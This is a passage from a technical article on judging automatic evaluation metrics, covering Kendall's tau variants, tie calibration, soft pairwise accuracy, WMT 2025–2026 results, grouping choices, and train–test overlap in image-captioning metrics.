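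This penalizes metrics such as COMET, whose scores have many decimal places and are almost never exactly equal. They would get no credit for pairs that the raters tied. On the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, the metric with perfect separation would get credit for only 400 of the 780 pairs. The second half of the proposal, tie calibration, therefore treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold, chosen to give the metric its highest accuracy.

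How much a tie threshold helps depends on the spacing of the scores. If the thumbs-up outputs score between 0.80 and 0.99 and the thumbs-down outputs between 0.10 and 0.29, a threshold of 0.30 ties all the pairs within each group and none across them, and the accuracy rises to 1. If the 40 scores are evenly spaced, no threshold gets every pair right. The best one ties outputs up to 13 places apart and gives 647 correct pairs, an accuracy of 0.83. In the six-output example, any threshold large enough to tie B and C would also make correct pairs wrong, so it is best to use no threshold.

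Choosing the threshold on the test data tunes one setting in each metric's favour. The advantage is small with thousands of pairs but could matter with a few dozen. Calibration can add ties to a metric with fine-grained scores, but it can't break the ties of an LLM judge that gives most outputs an 8.

### Tau beside Pearson and Spearman

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's applies Pearson's formula to their ranks, giving tied outputs the average of their ranks. For the six outputs, Pearson's correlation is 0.88, Spearman's is 0.84 and tau-b is 0.69. Tau is usually the smallest of the three because it is on a different scale, so a tau from one paper can't be compared directly with a Pearson correlation from another.

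If the two sets of scores jointly follow a normal distribution, there is an exact conversion. Pick two outputs at random and take the difference between their metric scores and the difference between their human scores. These differences also follow a joint normal distribution, with the same correlation r. The pair is concordant when both differences have the same sign, which has a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Putting that into tau = 2p − 1 gives:

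tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

A similar formula, (6/π) × arcsin(r/2), gives Spearman's correlation.

| Pearson | Spearman | Tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 74% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |

The conversion helps in reading reviews that pool results from many studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used an LLM judge on clinical tasks such as summarizing notes or answering medical questions. Studies that compared the judge with experts often found moderate to strong agreement, though this varied a lot by task. The measures of agreement included percentage agreement, Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance), and Pearson's and Spearman's correlations. A Pearson correlation of 0.69 would fit the description "moderate to strong", but it corresponds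 to a tau of about 0.48, which means the judge would order roughly one pair in four differently from the experts.

Real ratings are rarely normally distributed, because five-point scales produce ties and many human scores bunch near the top. The formula is good enough for checking whether two reported figures are roughly compatible, but calculating tau directly is better when the scores are available.

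The more important difference is that tau and Spearman's correlation use only the order of the scores, while Pearson's also uses their size. If a bug or an odd scale changed output A's metric score from 0.90 to 9.0, tau and Spearman's would stay the same because A was already in first place, but Pearson's would fall from 0.88 to 0.64. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, list two drawbacks of Pearson's correlation. It is sensitive to outliers, and it assumes a constant slope, meaning that a given step in the metric matches the same change in quality everywhere on the scale.

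Tau avoids both problems but counts every misordered pair equally. Ranking F, which the raters scored 1, above E, which they scored 2, lowers tau as much as ranking F above A, which they scored 5. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) argues that this makes tau vulnerable to small errors, because a slight change in the metric's scores can reverse the order of two translations of nearly equal quality. Tie-aware accuracy largely has the same weakness, since it also depends only on order.

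### Pairwise accuracy and soft pairwise accuracy

Translation researchers often report p as "pairwise accuracy", especially when they compare whole systems by their average scores. Exact ties between averages are very rare, so you can then calculate either pairwise accuracy or tau from the other. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) shows the equivalence by the same algebra as above.

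Accuracy and tau can give very different impressions of the same result. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, tested an LLM judge called TransRubric on 651 pairs of translations between Chinese and English. The judge agreed with an expert reference on 59.9% of them, better than seven of ten professional annotators, who averaged 54.7%. Without ties, those accuracies would correspond to taus of only 0.20 and 0.09. The comparison probably favours the annotators, because the experts built the reference by revising the annotators' own scores. Even so, the low figures suggest that the translations were hard to tell apart.

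One weakness of pairwise accuracy for systems is that it can take only a limited number of values. WMT's 2022 English–German test had 14 systems, which gives 91 pairs and 92 possible accuracies. Metrics that beat chance can use only the upper half of these. Thompson and colleagues found that the 21 metrics in that test had only 11 different accuracies, with five metrics sharing one value.

Kendall's tau also ignores how certain each comparison is. If the raters can barely separate two systems, their preference could easily have gone the other way, yet a metric gets full credit for matching it and none for missing it. Soft pairwise accuracy replaces each yes-or-no preference with a p-value.

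To get the p-value for systems i and j, the researcher starts with the difference between their average scores on the same inputs. For each input, a program then randomly decides whether to swap the two systems' scores, recalculates the difference between the averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that i is clearly better, a value near 1 means that j is clearly better, and a value around 0.5 means that the test can't separate them. The researcher does this once with the human scores and once with the metric's, and then averages over all pairs of systems:

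soft pairwise accuracy = average of (1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|)

Four invented cases show how it differs from the ordinary version:

| Situation | Human p | Metric p | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sure, same winner | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Humans sure, metric unsure, same winner | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Both unsure, opposite winners | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
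| Both sure, opposite winners | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

Thompson and colleagues tested the measure on data from WMT's 2022 and 2023 competitions. It produced similar scores to pairwise accuracy, but its ranking of the metrics changed less when they removed some translation systems. It also gave 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics. They interpret pairwise accuracy as the same measure with noise added by rounding to 0 or 1. Nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics, so these results show that the soft version is more stable, but not that it is closer to the truth.

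Soft pairwise accuracy is harder to interpret on its own. A metric whose scores were pure noise would have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it would average 0.5 on pairs where the raters are certain and 0.75 on pairs where they see no difference. A dataset full of near-equal systems therefore raises scores, and 0.80 on one test set may be less impressive than 0.75 on another. The result also depends on the number of inputs, because more inputs push the p-values of truly different systems towards 0 or 1 and bring the soft version closer to the ordinary one. The method also assumes that a system's score is the average of its scores on individual inputs, which isn't true of BLEU because it pools word counts over the whole test set.

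### What WMT used in 2025 and 2026

WMT's choices matter because many metric developers copy them. In 2025 it used soft pairwise accuracy to compare whole systems. For individual translations, it used tie-aware accuracy with tie calibration, comparing only translations of the same source text. The test covered 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems each.

Lavie and colleagues also reran the comparison of systems with ordinary pairwise accuracy. No metric's score changed by more than 0.033, and GPT-4.1 came first with 0.849 on both measures. Soft pairwise accuracy produced 20 significance groups of metrics, while the ordinary version produced 10. The grouping method can separate two metrics that don't differ significantly, so the number of groups is only a rough guide to how finely each measure distinguishes between metrics.

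WMT included a deliberately uninformed metric, SENTINEL-SRC, which provides a reference point for the scores on individual translations. It uses only the source text, so it must give every translation of the same source an identical score. It therefore ties every pair of those translations, and its accuracy should equal the share of pairs that the raters tied. That accuracy averaged 0.193 on the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

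Random scores without ties would get about half of the remaining 81% of pairs right, for an accuracy of 0.40. The best metric, YiSi-1, which compares word embeddings, reached 0.558. Several LLM judges did worse than random, including Claude 4 at 0.352 and DeepSeek-V3 at 0.368.

These judges clearly weren't guessing, since they scored 0.833 and 0.797 when ranking whole systems. Ties are the most likely explanation. When a judge gives two translations the same score and the raters don't, it gets no credit for the pair, whereas a random guess would be right half the time. Judges that answer in round numbers will often produce ties, and calibration can't separate tied scores. The ties average out over hundreds of inputs, which would explain why the same judges ranked systems well. Lavie and colleagues found the strength of the older metrics surprising and suggested other causes too, such as longer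 and more difficult source texts. Asking an LLM judge for finer scores, or averaging several of its answers, would be an easy way to test whether ties are the cause.

WMT (2026) changed how it collected the human scores. Annotators marked errors and then scored each translation from 0 to 100, with three systems' translations on the screen together, which should make the scores more comparable. According to *Hy-MT3*, the official evaluation kept soft pairwise accuracy for systems but replaced tie-aware accuracy with Pairwise Difference Pearson for individual translations. The overall ranking used the average of the two.

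*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* proposes Pairwise Difference Pearson as an alternative. For each pair of translations of the same source, it takes the difference between their human scores and the difference between their metric scores. It then computes Pearson's correlation between the two sets of differences over all sources. If every pair counts in both directions and every source has the same number of translations, this equals an ordinary Pearson correlation after subtracting each source's average from its scores. WMT's version is "screen-based", which presumably means it compares only translations that an annotator saw together.

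Ties need no special rule here, because a pair that the raters scored equally has a difference of zero. The further apart a metric scores such a pair, the more it is penalised. But the correlation is again sensitive to outliers, as Pearson's is, and a few very bad translations could dominate it.

Zheng and colleagues reproduce scores for the eight main translation directions from the organizers' findings paper, which Lavie and others published in October 2026. They add scores for their own TransRubric, run with Gemini 3.6 Flash. A selection of the scores follows.

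| Metric | Pairwise Difference Pearson | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TransRubric | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

LLM judges lead on both measures, a clear change from the 2025 results on individual translations. The new measure, the new rating method and newer models could each have contributed, and the published scores alone aren't enough to separate their effects. COMET-22 and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, rank in opposite orders on the two measures. chrF trails the leader by only 0.034 on soft pairwise accuracy but by 0.143 on individual translations. TransRubric's average (0.832) is 0.002 higher than plain Gemini's (0.830), but this gap has no confidence interval, so it is weak evidence that TransRubric's extra instructions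 help.

WMT's other 2026 evaluation tasks use measures other than correlation with human scores. For marking the errors in a translation, WMT uses an F-score, which combines the share of marked text that is wrong with the share of wrong text that the program marked, and gives major errors more weight. In a new task, programs label each translation as error-free or not. The human label is "error-free" if the translation scored at least 85 and the annotator marked no errors. WMT scores this task with the Matthews correlation coefficient because one label is likely to be far more common than the other. For two sets of yes-or-no labels, that coefficient is identical to tau-b. Because both sets are binary, a program that labels everything correctly can reach 1, and the cap of 0.716 does not apply.

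Tau-b is still used elsewhere. The *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT, a yearly conference on translating speech, uses soft pairwise accuracy for systems and tau-b for individual translations. Entrants that give coarse scores could still benefit from the resulting ties.

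## Choosing which outputs and systems to rank

Kendall's tau is calculated from pairs, so its value depends on which pairs a researcher includes. A test set with 100 inputs and 16 systems contains 1,600 outputs. Comparing the systems by their average scores gives 120 pairs, and comparing the 16 outputs for each input gives 12,000. Comparing every output with every other gives about 1.28 million pairs, but fewer than 1% of those pair two outputs for the same input. The same metric can have a very different tau on each of these sets of pairs.

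### System-level, within-input and pooled tau

Let x_ij be the metric's score for system j's output on input i, and h_ij the human score. With N inputs and J systems, let x̄_j and h̄_j be system j's averages over the N inputs. Then:

system-level tau = tau(x̄_1 … x̄_J, h̄_1 … h̄_J)

within-input tau = (1/N) × Σ_i tau(x_i1 … x_iJ, h_i1 … h_iJ)

pooled tau = tau(x_11 … x_NJ, h_11 … h_NJ)

The system-level version averages each system's scores over all inputs, then computes one correlation across systems. The within-input version computes a correlation for each input and averages the results. The pooled version computes one correlation over all outputs, regardless of input. Other papers call the within-input version "input-level", "summary-level" or "segment-wise", and the pooled version "global". "Segment-level" can mean either the within-input or the pooled version, so a paper that uses the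 term needs to include a formula.

In the invented table below, each cell gives the metric's score and then a human score out of 100.

| Input | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 0.95 / 92 | 0.80 / 85 | 0.70 / 78 |
| Article 2 | 0.50 / 66 | 0.53 / 58 | 0.55 / 55 |
| Article 3 | 0.20 / 34 | 0.22 / 31 | 0.25 / 20 |
| Average | 0.55 / 64 | 0.52 / 58 | 0.50 / 51 |

On average scores, both the metric and the raters rank A first, B second and C third, so the system-level tau is 1. The metric orders the summaries of Article 1 as the raters do but reverses the raters' order for Articles 2 and 3, so the within-input tau is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33. Pooling all the summaries gives 36 pairs. Nine of them compare summaries of the same article, and the metric orders three of these correctly and six wrongly. The other 27 compare summaries of different articles, and the metric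 orders all of them correctly because both it and the raters score the summaries of Article 1 highest and those of Article 3 lowest. The pooled tau is therefore (30 − 6)/36 = 0.67.

When there are no ties, the tau for a set of pairs is the average of the taus for its parts, weighted by the number of pairs in each part. Here the weighted average is (27 × 1 + 9 × (−0.33))/36, which is again 0.67. Most of the problems in this section come from a part with many pairs that are easy to order correctly.

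Someone choosing which summarizer to deploy needs the system-level tau, and here the best system does get the highest metric score. Someone who generates several summaries of each article and keeps the best needs the within-input tau, as does anyone who uses the metric as a reward in training. For two of the three articles, the worst summary gets the highest metric score. Pooled tau suits applying a single cut-off to all outputs, such as sending every summary that scores below 0.40 to an editor. A company with only one system can compute tau across that system's outputs, which gives 1 for each system in the table.

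A metric that ignores the output can have a higher pooled correlation than metrics that use it. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* reports results for two such metrics on WMT's 2024 English–German data, one that uses only the source text and one that uses only the reference translation. Like SENTINEL-SRC in WMT's 2025 test, both give every translation of a source the same score, so their within-source correlation is zero. Their pooled Pearson correlations were 0.26 and 0.25, ranking 13th and 15th of 26 metrics, ahead of BERTScore (0.20) and BLEU (0.15). They probably achieve these correlations by detecting difficult sources, which systems tend to translate badly. This can help an editor decide what to check, but it can't help anyone choose between two translations of the same source.

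A high pooled correlation doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of systems either. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) explains that the same metric score can correspond to different human scores for different systems. If translations that score 0.80 are good when they come from one system and mediocre when they come from another, the metric's averages will favour the second system.

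Within-input tau-b is undefined (zero divided by zero) when the metric gives all the outputs for an input the same score. Counting such inputs as zero is stricter than skipping them, because skipping them judges the metric only on inputs where its scores differ. If the raters tied all the outputs for an input, that input can't test any metric, so it is fair to leave it out.

### Which groupings separate metrics best

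Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 12 correlation measures, which combine four groupings (the three above and correlation within each system) with Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients. They divided six collections of human ratings into 30 subsets by task and by the quality rated, and scored the outputs with 32 metrics, 18 of which were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judges. No two of the 12 measures ranked the metrics in the same order on SummEval, and measures with different groupings disagreed most.

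They ran two tests on each correlation measure. The first tested how well the measure distinguishes between metrics. They calculated a p-value for the difference between the two correlations in each of the 496 pairs of metrics, then averaged the p-values, so a low average is good. The second tested how stable the measure's ranking of metrics is. They split the inputs in half at random, ranked the 32 metrics on each half, calculated the tau between the two rankings, and averaged it over 1,000 splits.

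| Grouping | Average p-value, Pearson | Average p-value, tau | Stability, Pearson | Stability, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.774 | 0.753 |
| Within input | 0.128 | 0.149 | 0.768 | 0.739 |
| Within system | 0.168 | 0.192 | 0.653 | 0.618 |
| System averages | 0.136 | 0.381 | 0.698 | 0.486 |

Pooled Pearson correlation did best on both tests. System-level tau had the highest average p-value and the second least stable ranking, after system-level Spearman. One reason is that tau, like pairwise accuracy, can take only a few values. Twenty of the 30 subsets have only five or six systems, and with five systems and no ties, tau can take only 11 values. But system-level tau still had the highest average p-value on nine of the ten subsets with 16 systems.

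These tests assess only precision, so a measure can do well on them and still measure the wrong thing. Pooled Pearson, for example, placed a metric that never reads the translation in the middle of the table. Anyone choosing between systems still needs a system-level measure, but the result is a warning that 16 systems are too few to rank several good metrics. Gao and colleagues note that they did no theoretical analysis and that their conclusions may not hold for every task.

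They also averaged between one and ten answers from each GPT judge, which gives finer scores. Agreement with the raters rose for six of the 12 measures but hardly changed for the six that use system averages or tau.

Gao's later paper with Sicilia and Shi, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), describes a measure that keeps the system-level question but uses more of the data. For each pair of systems, it takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores on every input. It then squares the Pearson correlation between the two sets of differences and averages the squares over all pairs. The result estimates the share of human ratings a metric could save someone who combines a small rated sample with metric scores on many more inputs. A correlation of 0.6 for a pair of systems would save about 36% of the ratings.

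On WMT data, this measure separated metrics better and ranked them more stably than the existing system-level measures. But squaring removes the sign, so a metric that consistently ranks the worse output higher still gets a high score. That does no harm if human ratings are available to correct it, but the measure doesn't show whether the metric can be trusted alone.

### Scoring systems on every available input

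Human ratings are scarce and metric scores are usually easy to compute, yet most checks calculate both on the same small set of outputs. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) examined two sets of news summaries, SummEval (16 systems) and REALSumm (25 systems), in which people had rated 100 summaries per system. The articles come from a test set of 11,490, and researchers who compare summarizers report ROUGE scores on all of it. Earlier checks had therefore tested 100-article averages, which nobody uses in practice.

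The remedy is to calculate the mean metric score x̄_j over all 11,490 articles and keep the mean human score h̄_j over the 100 that people rated. This cut the variance of the systems' metric scores by about 99%, as expected with 115 times as many articles. When systems were ranked on two random draws of 100 articles, the tau between the two rankings was typically 0.6 to 0.8. With the full set, the rankings were almost identical. The 95% confidence intervals for the system-level tau narrowed by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. Before the change, the interval for one version of ROUGE on SummEval had run from −0.09 to 0.84.

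Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human ratings. When systems were ranked using two random draws of 100 rated articles, the two rankings agreed with a tau of at most about 0.8 to 0.85. On SummEval, agreement was already levelling off as more articles were added, so Deutsch and colleagues expect better rater training to help more than extra ratings.

The method works only for system averages, because the other two groupings need both a human score and a metric score for each output. It is also more expensive with an LLM judge, which would need about 184,000 calls to score sixteen systems on 11,490 articles, although 1,000 articles per system would already remove around 90% of the variance.

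### Easy pairs and close pairs

Suppose a metric has a tau of 0.51 on 20 good systems, which make 190 pairs. A researcher adds 20 very poor systems that any metric can distinguish from the good ones. The metric correctly orders all 400 new pairs of one good and one poor system, and again has a tau of 0.51 on the 190 pairs of poor systems. The overall tau rises to (0.51 × 380 + 400)/780 = 0.76, although the metric is no better at ranking the good systems.

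In 2024, the organizers of a retrieval competition ranked 75 systems twice, once using human judgements of relevance and once using an LLM judge called UMBRELA. The two rankings had a tau of 0.89, and the organizers concluded that the LLM judge could replace the human judges. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reports that tau fell to 0.84 when the 15 weakest systems were removed.

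That small drop implies that the removed pairs were very easy to order. The 75 systems make 2,775 pairs and the remaining 60 make 1,770. For the total to come out at 0.89, the 1,005 pairs that involved a weak system must have had a tau of about 0.98 (or between 0.94 and 1, allowing for rounding). Over a third of the pairs were therefore almost no test of whether the rankings agreed. Among the top 20 systems tau was 0.51, and among the top 15 it was 0.56.

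The low figures show that 0.89 is the wrong number for someone who wants to know whether a new system beats the current best. They don't prove that UMBRELA has a special weakness at the top, because any imperfect metric would do worse on a narrow range of good systems. The human ranking of the best systems is also uncertain, because Clarke and Dietz had human judgements for only 27 queries.

The choice of systems also matters because developers can build a metric into the system it is supposed to judge. Clarke's team designed one of the entries to exploit automatic judging by using an LLM's relevance judgements to order its results. It came fifth according to UMBRELA and 28th according to the human judges. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system using UMBRELA's own judgements to reorder its results. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 and was −0.40 among the top five. A tau measured on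 systems that weren't optimized for the metric may not hold once developers start optimizing for it.

Deutsch and colleagues surveyed 23 papers on news summarization from 2020 and 2021 and found that the best system beat the second best by an average of 0.49 points of ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, on a scale of 0 to 100. To measure how such close comparisons affect tau, they recalculated it using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores.

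| Metric and dataset | All pairs | Close pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 (gap under 0.5 points) |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 (gap under 0.5 points) |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 (closest 20% of pairs) |

For the size of improvement that papers typically report, ROUGE-1 agreed with human judgements about as often as expected by chance. Gaps of five to ten points were much more reliable and accounted for most of the metric's positive correlation.

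These figures come from few pairs of systems. SummEval's 16 systems make 120 pairs, so the closest fifth contains only 24. A tau of 0.08 on 24 pairs means the metric ordered 13 correctly and 11 incorrectly, while 0.42 means 17 correctly and seven incorrectly. Three more correct pairs would raise either figure by 0.25. Raters may also be unable to separate close systems reliably with 100 articles, in which case even a perfect metric would have a low tau. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend asking people to compare similar systems directly. They also recommend reporting tau for several sizes of gap as well as the usual figure, so that a reader who sees a gain of 0.5 points can look up how often people would agree with a gain of that size.

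Testing only close pairs can miss important mistakes. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that pairs that are far apart currently reveal more about an LLM judge, because judges still get many of them wrong on some tasks and those mistakes matter most. It predicts that close pairs will become more important as judges improve. For a new metric on an unfamiliar task, it makes sense to check first whether the metric fails on pairs that are far apart.

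*Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) found that translation metrics were least accurate at ordering poor translations and became more accurate as quality rose. The ranking of the metrics also depended on which system's translations they scored. A metric can therefore easily separate good translations from bad ones and still be poor at choosing the better of two bad ones, which matters to people who work with small or older models.

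### An audit of image-caption metrics

Easy cases can also dominate a test set of single outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, which audits the data behind the image captioning metrics Polos, DENEB and Pearl. These metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings of captions. Each came with its own collection of ratings on a five-level scale (Polaris for Polos, Nebula for DENEB and Spica for Pearl), split into a training set and a test set. Papers report one pooled figure per test set, usually tau-c.

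About a quarter of the entries in each of these test sets have the lowest possible score, mostly because the caption describes a different image. Zhang and colleagues split tau-c exactly into a part for detecting these captions and a part for ranking the rest.

Call the lowest-scoring captions L and all the others A, with n_L and n_A members out of n. There are three kinds of pair:

- Two captions from L have the same human score, so they are ties and contribute nothing.
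- One caption from each group gives n_L × n_A pairs. The share that the metric orders correctly is the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for separating the groups, so concordant minus discordant pairs equals n_L × n_A × (2 × AUC − 1).
- Two captions from A contribute whatever the metric achieves on A alone, which is tau-c(A) × n_A² × (m_A − 1) / (2 × m_A), where m_A is the number of different human scores in A.

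Multiplying the sum by tau-c's factor, 2m / (n² × (m − 1)), where m is the number of different human scores overall, gives:

tau-c = w_detect × (2 × AUC − 1) + w_rank × tau-c(A)

w_detect = (2m / (m − 1)) × (n_L × n_A / n²)

w_rank = (m × (m_A − 1)) / ((m − 1) × m_A) × (n_A² / n²)

The weights depend only on the test set. In Polaris, 23.7% of the entries have the lowest score, m is 5 and m_A is 4, so w_detect = 2.5 × 0.237 × 0.763 = 0.45 and w_rank = 0.9375 × 0.763² = 0.55. The best metric on Polaris was an LLM judge that can read images, with an AUC of 0.967 and a tau-c(A) of about 0.33. Detection contributes 0.45 × (2 × 0.967 − 1) = 0.42 to its reported tau of 0.60, and ranking contributes the other 0.55 × 0.33 = 0.18. A metric that separated every mismatched caption from the others but ordered the others at random would reach 0.45, three quarters of the best score.

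| Test set | Entries with the lowest score | Best tau | Share of it from detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 24% | 0.605 | 70% |
| Spica | 26% | 0.631 | 73% |
| Nebula | 26% | 0.559 | 68% |
| Composite | 28% | 0.663 | 61% |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 58% | 0.599 | 86% |
| Flickr8k-CF | 88% | 0.404 | 97% |

Metrics need to detect the captions that people rated lowest, but this skill no longer distinguishes them. Excluding metrics that only count shared words, detection AUCs on Polaris ranged from 0.96 to 0.97, a difference that can change overall tau by only about 0.01. The same metrics' tau on the remaining captions ranged from 0.20 to 0.33, which changes overall tau by about 0.07. On Polaris and Spica, a program that compared each caption with the human-written ones, without using the image, had an AUC of 0.98 for detecting captions whose single rating was the lowest score.

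The ranking of metrics also depends on which captions are included. On all three recent test sets, CLIP-S, which measures how well a caption matches an image, agrees with human judgements better than single-word BLEU does over all captions, but worse once the lowest-scoring ones are removed. CLIP-S was designed to detect mismatches, while BLEU can compare the wording with the human captions, which probably helps it with small differences in quality.

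A tau of 0.33 on the better captions seems low, so Zhang and colleagues compared it with the agreement between human raters. In place of the metric's score, they used the average of the other raters' scores for the same caption, and calculated its tau with each single rating. On Polaris this was 0.31, slightly below the best automatic judges. Single ratings are noisy, and 0.31 is a reference point rather than an upper limit.

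The pooled figure is also almost no test of whether a metric can rank outputs for the same input. Polaris has 26,122 test entries but only 539 pairs of captions that describe the same image and have different human scores, while Flickr8k-Expert has 14,605 such pairs. When Zhang and colleagues tested which of two captions for the same image a metric prefers, they could not distinguish between any two of the eight best metrics on Polaris or on Spica.

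### Test samples in the training data

The three collections build on one another and share source images. File names differed between them, so Zhang and colleagues identified overlapping entries by matching the images' pixels and the exact text of the captions. The Spica training set contained 68.4% of the Polaris test set (17,856 of 26,122 entries), and the Nebula training set contained 50.2%. Polaris's training set in turn held 24.4% of Nebula's test entries and 43.3% of Spica's.

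Of the captions shared between Spica's training set and Polaris's test set, 96.7% had identical average human ratings in both. A looser search that allowed for re-saved images and small changes in wording raised the main overlaps by less than one percentage point. The duplicated captions make up only 32% of Polaris's distinct captions but a larger share of its entries, because Polaris stores each rating as a separate entry and the duplicated captions are the ones that several people rated.

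Each original paper tested its new metric on data that the metric's training set did not contain, so those papers largely avoid the problem of overlap between training and test data. The problem arises when someone compares metrics across collections. For example, three later papers used Polos as a baseline on the Nebula test set, although almost a quarter of that set was in Polos's training data.

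To test whether overlap inflates scores, Zhang and colleagues retrained Pearl from its public code. They trained one version on the Spica training set as released and another on a cleaned set without the 42,493 entries (13.7%) whose captions appear in any test set. Averaged over three training runs each, tau on Polaris was 0.613 with the released set and 0.576 with the cleaned set.

Removing data can weaken a model even when the data aren't duplicates, so they also trained a control model. Its training data kept the duplicates but lost the same number of entries as the cleaned data, of a similar kind. They then compared all three models within separate parts of the test set.

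| Polaris test entries | Number | Gain of released over cleaned | Gain of control over cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption and image in training set | 17,856 | +0.065 | +0.074 |
| Only the image in training set | 5,987 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Image not in training set | 2,279 | +0.012 | +0.002 |

The advantage is almost entirely on the duplicated entries, and the control retains all of it. On those entries, the versions trained on the duplicates led by 0.025 after one pass through the data and by 0.104 after five, although only one training run on each side lasted five passes. On all other entries, the versions stayed within 0.005 of each other. We would expect this pattern from memorized ratings. The flat middle row is weak evidence because 84% of its entries have the lowest score, so most of their pairs are ties and tau can barely change.

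Comparing one model's tau on duplicated and new entries would have been misleading. Even the cleaned version had a tau of 0.28 on the duplicated entries and 0.59 on those with new images, because only 3% of the duplicated entries have the lowest score, compared with 24% of the new ones.

DENEB hardly benefited from its duplicates, with a gain of 0.003 and an interval that included zero. Its training set stores each caption once with an average score, whereas Spica stores one entry per rating, so Pearl was trained on each duplicated caption about six times per pass. The gain also depends on the type of model. In a separate experiment on the same overlap between Spica and Polaris, a simple linear model gained 0.02 from having seen the test entries and a three-layer neural network gained 0.08. Researchers therefore can't work out from the overlap alone how much to subtract from a published score.

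Pearl trained on the released data would have come first on Polaris in 99.8% of the redrawn test sets that Zhang and colleagues used to measure uncertainty, but the version trained on the cleaned data came 12th.

They also fitted a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, to the same kind of human scores. Its inputs were numerical descriptions of the image and texts, produced by existing networks that the researchers left unchanged. It came fourth on all three recent test sets, ahead of Polos, DENEB and Pearl by 0.003 to 0.021. In 18 comparisons, against three rival metrics on each of six test sets, it was significantly better in eight and significantly worse in one.

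The comparison somewhat favours the ridge regression, because it used a newer image network, SigLIP. When the regression used the same older network as Polos, the two were indistinguishable on the recent test sets. Most of what these metrics add therefore seems to come from the image network rather than the architecture on top of it.

With the duplicates removed, the recent test sets don't reliably rank the three learned metrics. Only one of nine differences between them was significant, and the leader changed from set to set. LLM judges with no training on these ratings came first on the recent sets. Rigel, a judge trained on human scores, came first on the three older sets, but Zhang and colleagues could not rank it on the recent ones because its training code is not public.

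### Checks to run on one's own test set

Several of these checks need only a few lines of code and no new ratings.

- Decide which choice the metric will inform, and use the matching grouping. Report the number of inputs, systems and untied pairs with the tau. A pooled tau on thousands of outputs may include only a few hundred comparisons between answers to the same input.
- Score the outputs with a metric that sees only the input, and with one that only measures length. If either has a substantial tau, a good result for the real metric needs to be well above it.
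- Calculate w_detect from the human scores before running any metric. If 30% of outputs have the lowest of five scores, it is 2.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.53, and a metric that finds the failures and does nothing else will reach that. Report the AUC for the failures and the tau for the rest.
- For a system-level tau, remove the weakest fifth of the systems and recalculate. Then do the same for the closest fifth of the pairs, and say how many pairs are left. If there are only a couple of dozen, the result is a reason to collect more direct comparisons between similar systems.
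- Search for test items in everything that shaped the metric, including examples in the judge's prompt and any data used to tune that prompt. Match the text itself after removing capitals and punctuation, because identifiers change. If there is an overlap, retrain or retune without it and compare the two versions on the overlapping and the clean items separately. For a commercial LLM whose training data is secret, newly written inputs are the safest option.
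- If the metric learned from human ratings, fit a simple linear model to the same ratings. A complex metric that can't beat it has not yet justified its extra parts.
- Use texts from the field where the metric will work. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ramprasad and colleagues in which two families of metrics for factual accuracy had Spearman correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 with human judgements on news summaries. On biomedical summaries, the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.11.

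## Putting an interval around tau for limited test data

Tau is computed on a limited sample of inputs and systems, and another sample of the same kind would have given a different value. Rerunning the metric on the same outputs can't measure this sampling error, because the inputs and systems don't change.

A formula gives a quick confidence interval for tau when the outputs are independent. In most test sets they aren't, because many systems answer the same inputs. Researchers then use the bootstrap, which resamples the data thousands of times.

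### A formula for independent outputs

The formula adapts a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for Pearson's correlation. Tau can't go above 1, so when the true value is high, the estimates from different samples bunch up under the limit and spread out below it. Fisher's transformation stretches the ends of the scale, which makes the spread roughly symmetrical. One calculates the interval on the stretched scale and converts it back:

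z = arctanh(tau) = ½ × ln((1 + tau) / (1 − tau))

standard error of z = √(0.437 / (n − 4))

95% interval = tanh(z ± 1.96 × standard error)

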